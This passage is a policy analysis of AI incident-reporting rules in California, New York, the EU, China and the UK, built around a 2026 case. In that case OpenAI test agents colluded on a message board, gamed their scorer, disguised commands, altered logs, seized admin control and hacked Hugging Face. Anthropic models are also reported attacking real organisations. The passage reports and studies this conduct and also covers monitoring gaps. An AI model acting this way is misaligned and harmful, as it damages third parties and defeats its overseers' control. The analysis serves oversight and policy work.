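A combined law could also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Wang and Wu suggest exploring a social security levy on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale, based on changes in profits, value added and wages. The idea deserves debate, but business groups would fight it hard. If the levy were in the same bill as a duty to report escaped models, legislators might reject both.

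Once job protection counts as safety, an official can defend almost any job as human oversight. A company might then employ hundreds of people to approve an AI agent's decisions, one every few seconds, which would preserve the jobs without giving anyone control. Yicai Global quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state information centre, who wants to regulate unnecessary displacement that brings society no benefit. That is a better basis for protecting jobs because it doesn't require claiming that the workers are there to stop the AI.

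Separate instruments therefore make more sense, with shared data and a joint rule on keeping human skills in critical services. China's arrangement is close to this. TC260's framework lists the risks together, but the State Council handles employment through the labour and planning departments. A government that copied only the framework would leave out most of China's response to the employment risks.

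### Recognising an empty warning

A warning about jobs or schools commits a government to very little unless someone is responsible for acting on it, a statistic shows whether conditions are getting worse, and money is available when they do. The table compares several of the measures on these points.

| Measure | Who is responsible | What they measure or count | Money or numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
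| China's framework, version 1.0, entry on social order | Nobody named | Nothing | None |
| China's employment guidelines, October 2026 | Labour and planning departments | AI use, jobs created and replaced, skills needed | None stated |
| US AI Action Plan | Mainly the Labor Department | AI's effect on the labour market | Discretionary funds, no amount |
| UK training programme | Government, with companies | Workers trained | 10 million by 2030 |
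| EU adjustment fund | Commission and member states | Redundancies, normally at least 200 | Part of the cost of support |
| Singapore's training credit | National skills agency | Use of the credit | S$4,000 per eligible citizen |

In the Chinese guidelines, companies are "encouraged" to "explore" a buffer period, and officials assess projects outside the market-approval process "in light of actual conditions". This wording lets both companies and officials do nothing. Some vagueness is reasonable in a first document, since provinces differ and nobody knows how large the effects will be. It will be harder to excuse if the next version uses the same words and the survey has not appeared.

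When a government promises to support displaced workers without publishing a budget, the public may not see how much the promise would cost. As a hypothetical example, a country might expect AI to displace 100,000 workers a year. Paying each of them $1,500 a month for six months would cost $900 million, and giving each a $3,000 course would raise the total to $1.2 billion. If the finance ministry has set aside $50 million, the programme can help about 4,000 people, and the labour ministry should say so before it announces a national buffer period.

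An indicator is useful only if it can bring bad news and somebody then has to act. A drafter who wanted to cover people whom employers never hire could write the following, with figures suited to the country:

> Each quarter, the statistics office shall publish the number of people under 25 hired into the occupations most exposed to AI. If this hiring falls for two consecutive quarters by at least 10 percentage points more than in other occupations, the labour ministry shall, within 30 days, open the retraining fund to applicants under 25.

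The comparison with other occupations keeps an ordinary recession from triggering the clause, since hiring would fall in nearly all occupations during a recession. It does not prove that AI caused the fall in hiring, but that proof is unnecessary because the applicants need work whatever the cause. The statistics office should fix the list of occupations in advance, because a ministry short of money could otherwise remove the ones where hiring had fallen most.

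The equivalent for schools would be a yearly test that a sample of pupils take without AI, on material they had to learn by themselves. The education ministry could compare schools that use AI tutors heavily with similar schools that do not, and pause new purchases if the heavy users fell behind.

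## Responding to an incident: one case under each country's rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this the day after it worked out what had happened, but few governments had rules that clearly required the company to tell them. The duty to report depends mainly on whether anyone was hurt under California's law, on how much damage there was under China's rules, and partly on whether the model is on the market under the EU's.

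### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, because the aim was to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone, but they left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software, and then used that service to reach the internet.

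*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to get the answers within hours, but feared the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

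The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical.

This was a control incident rather than a loss of control. It was not self-replication either, because the group grew only by adding agents that OpenAI had already started.

### The warnings before the break-in

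OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After the software service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and restarted cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
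- **11–13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, announced it publicly.
- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

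OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The version available in July might have done worse, because the current one may benefit from what the company learned afterwards. But OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work this way and had not extended the monitoring to these evaluations.

The independent inquiry cannot establish who should have acted. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's opening statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and the earlier events in training from their review. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

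### Anthropic's four incidents

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it found three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises built by a contractor. In the incident with the most serious effect on a victim, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

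These models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out. Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions to finish the task. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

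The change matters for reporting rules because a company may get the cause wrong in its first report. A short deadline still helps contain an incident, but regulators also need a later report on why it happened.

Anthropic's first search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so the intrusions might have gone undetected without the search.

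### California and New York

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

No published account reports injuries at Hugging Face or suggests damage near $1 billion, so the only clause of the law that might still apply covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. There is some evidence of such deception. Greenblatt reports that agents disguised one command as another in more than 96 transcripts, and that some tried to alter logs. The law's exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably would not apply, since ExploitGym tests hacking.

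But the disguised commands were all trials that were easy to notice, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a control, and that the deception did not show the "materially increased catastrophic risk" the law requires. The state could answer that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". A company should not have to settle such questions to know whether it must report a break-in.

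New York's RAISE Act would have shortened the deadline to 72 hours, but it does not apply until January 2027. Its amended definition is close to California's, so the same dispute over whether the incident is reportable could arise there.

### The EU's graded deadlines

Signatories of the EU code report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement and depends on the harm:

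- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model's self-exfiltration.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. This schedule suits cases like Anthropic's, where the explanation changed after the first disclosure.

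The Hugging Face break-in fits the five-day category fairly well, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July. It is unclear whether the duty covers an internal model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, but the AI Act exempts some research.

### China and the United Kingdom

Suppose the same incident had happened at a developer in Beijing. Under China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which have applied since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other companies must report to the provincial cyberspace regulator within four hours. These are by far the shortest deadlines in the comparison, but they apply only to incidents graded "relatively major" or above, such as those that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leak the personal data of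 more than a million people.

These measures concern what happened to a network, whoever or whatever caused it, so a company could not avoid them by blaming an AI agent. They would not cover an agent that escaped but did little damage. The published facts about Hugging Face include no figure for losses, so the grade is uncertain.

China's national emergency plan, which the party and the State Council revised in February 2025, covers AI security alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The Chinese system divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the mechanisms for preventing and warning of AI emergencies were still under development. The plan gives officials a structure for coordinating ministries in a large emergency, but it doesn't specify any test result or agent behaviour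 that would trigger a response.

Britain does not require AI developers to report such an incident. A hacked company may have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours if personal data leaked, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and certain suppliers to give an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, but it would not obviously cover AI developers.

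| Rules | Was the break-in reportable? | Whom to tell, and how fast | What the authority could order | What the definition turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Arguable, through the clause on deception | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority, 24 hours if danger is imminent | Nothing directly; the attorney general can go to court | **Injury**, or **damage** above $1 billion; deception is the exception |
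| New York, from January 2027 | Arguable, for similar reasons | The state, 72 hours | Nothing directly; the state can seek fines | **Injury** or very large **damage**, much as in California |
| EU code | Probably, if the law covers the model | AI Office, five days | Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can request a restriction or recall and fine a refusal | Type of harm, and **deployment** |
| China | Only if graded "relatively major" or above | Provincial cyberspace regulator, four hours for most companies | Correction of security faults; its power to suspend AI services may not reach unreleased models | **Damage** to networks, data or the economy |
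| United Kingdom | No | Nobody | Nothing under AI law | No definition |

### When the clock starts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have met every deadline in the table except perhaps China's, if the company had also sent it to the right office. The break-in was already over by then, so this is weak evidence about whether the deadlines would have prevented harm. The table below shows when reports would have been due if earlier events had been reportable.

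| Clock starts | 72 hours | Five days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first security alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, administrator-level compromise found | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A report due on 2 July might have led an official to ask why the evaluation was still running. A report due on 10 July would have left one day to read it and reach someone at OpenAI. With a 15-day limit, neither report would have been due before 11 July.

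To get the earlier warning, drafters would have to make the escape itself reportable, for instance by requiring a report whenever an agent gains access or permissions that its operators did not authorise. The objection is that this would produce too many reports, because agents constantly probe their limits and most attempts fail. The rule could instead require individual reports only for successful attempts that reach the internet or gain administrator rights, and a monthly count of lesser events.

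A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company little reason to look for incidents. Anthropic did not notice its January incident for about seven months, and that delay would not have broken a 72-hour rule. Requiring companies to search their test records regularly would close this gap, though even a willing company can miss something, as Anthropic did in its first search.

### California's lawsuit

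California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state did not have to show that the break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.

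The nuisance claim is useful to the state because it concerns danger to the public, so the state does not have to find an injured person. The court may not accept that theory. The deception claim is more conventional, but it depends on what OpenAI promised.

According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these events may have been only control incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information and heavily redacted messages. If true, this is a good argument for a broader reporting duty, since with one the state would not have had to sue to learn what the incidents were.

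The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The other remedies matter more, because Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

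Other states had also asked questions. On 3 August a coalition of 15 demanded transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI itself asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company's support should make amendments easier to pass, but legislators would still need to check whether its proposed rules would have caught its own incident.

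### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

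Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption lets scientists experiment without preparing the paperwork for a commercial product, but it is harder to defend now that a failed experiment can spread outside the lab.

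OpenAI's description of its model could therefore have legal consequences. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the stronger of the two models involved "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. A company preparing a model for the European market would find it harder to claim that the work was pure research.

The exemption fits the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less well, because OpenAI sells a version of it. Greenblatt estimates that this model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and some of its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a special configuration with reduced safeguards, but the Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use.

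The Act also says that "testing in real world conditions" is not exempt. It uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase fits an accidental escape poorly, even though this one involved Hugging Face, a real company.

Timing is another difficulty, because the break-in ended about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Investigators may therefore find it easier to examine whether the companies' present safeguards are adequate. A clearer law would keep the exemption for contained experiments but end it when a model under test reaches a computer its developer does not control.

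### Detection from outside the company

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its servers, but the organisations that Claude attacked did not notice the attacks. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. A government that relies on developers' reports will learn only about incidents that developers detect and either choose or are required to disclose.

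Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how far outsiders could detect such events from public sources. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and digital investigation, and identified 12 traces that a system outside human control might leave. They give priority to three kinds of monitoring:

- collecting conversations in which users report deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour;
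- looking for unexpected connections or copies in public records of internet infrastructure;
- comparing what an AI system tells its operators with what it does.

The first requires few resources, and one observatory has already collected hundreds of cases from users. This approach would not have helped in July because the main model had no public users. The second better fits the needs of a government worried about self-replication, but Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as low unless a regulator has access to private data.

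They consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models the most reliable place to look for an agent, since it has to contact the model each time it reasons. Monitoring this traffic would detect an agent on a hacked laptop that calls a model in the cloud. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the models ran on their developer's own systems. It would also miss a copied model running locally.

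Other traces on the list would have been more useful. The agents posted results to public repositories, and one complained on the message board that another's programs were updating a public page every few minutes. Bollinger and colleagues include both public repository activity and continuous work at an inhuman pace among their 12 traces, although they warn that ordinary automation can easily produce the same pace. An analyst might have noticed something odd but been unable to tell whether it came from an AI agent or a criminal's script.

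The study appeared in June 2026, before the summer's disclosures, and nobody had tested its methods on a confirmed loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone cannot detect one in real time or with high confidence. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, that would work with safety institutes to obtain private data. They think it could start now with philanthropic funding. That would be quicker than a treaty, but cloud companies would have little reason to share customer data with a charity unless a law allowed or required it.

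Investigating an incident also requires outsiders. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and allow independent study of what caused the misbehaviour in the most serious ones. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to records from outside the dates of the incidents. In both cases, however, the company had to agree to the terms.

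### The power to suspend

No authority in the United States or Britain could have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation in July without going to court. A court can issue an order only after someone learns of the danger and brings a case, and California filed its suit four months later.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. This is evidence that a company can stop expensive work when it takes a danger seriously. But OpenAI chose when to pause and will choose when to resume. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if it neared certain danger thresholds.

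One of OpenAI's new internal rules would be worth copying into law. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The evaluation on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it after a sufficiently severe alert unless they could show that it was safe to continue.

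A company whose test is suspended on these terms loses some computing time and is delayed. An authority would need a higher threshold for suspending a model that hospitals or power companies depend on, because the suspension could itself do harm. It would also need a plan for keeping those services running.

### Plans that people have rehearsed

Stix and colleagues argue that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so preparation would be necessary even if misalignment were solved. They call for broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and for developers and users to work out in advance how a failure could spread between connected systems. They argue from theory and give no probability, but the July incident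 illustrates several of the practical problems.

OpenAI took ten days to shut down the models, even though they ran on computers it controlled. It began stopping the evaluation soon after the alert on 19 July. It reported that the research model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, stopped all related training and use on 25 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July. A plan for self-replication should therefore include a current inventory of every running copy and a way to contact the owners of outside machines.

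Defenders also need AI models that can help them investigate attacks. AsiaOne reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because tighter restrictions meant to stop criminals made American models less useful for the work. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. A government could arrange such access for hospitals, banks and emergency teams before they need it.

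A rehearsal could start with the alert of 27 June. The organisers would tell company staff and officials only what OpenAI's responders knew that day, and let them decide whether to stop the evaluation and whom to call. The organisers could then add the crash of 4 July and Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, and record how long the participants took to connect the three events.
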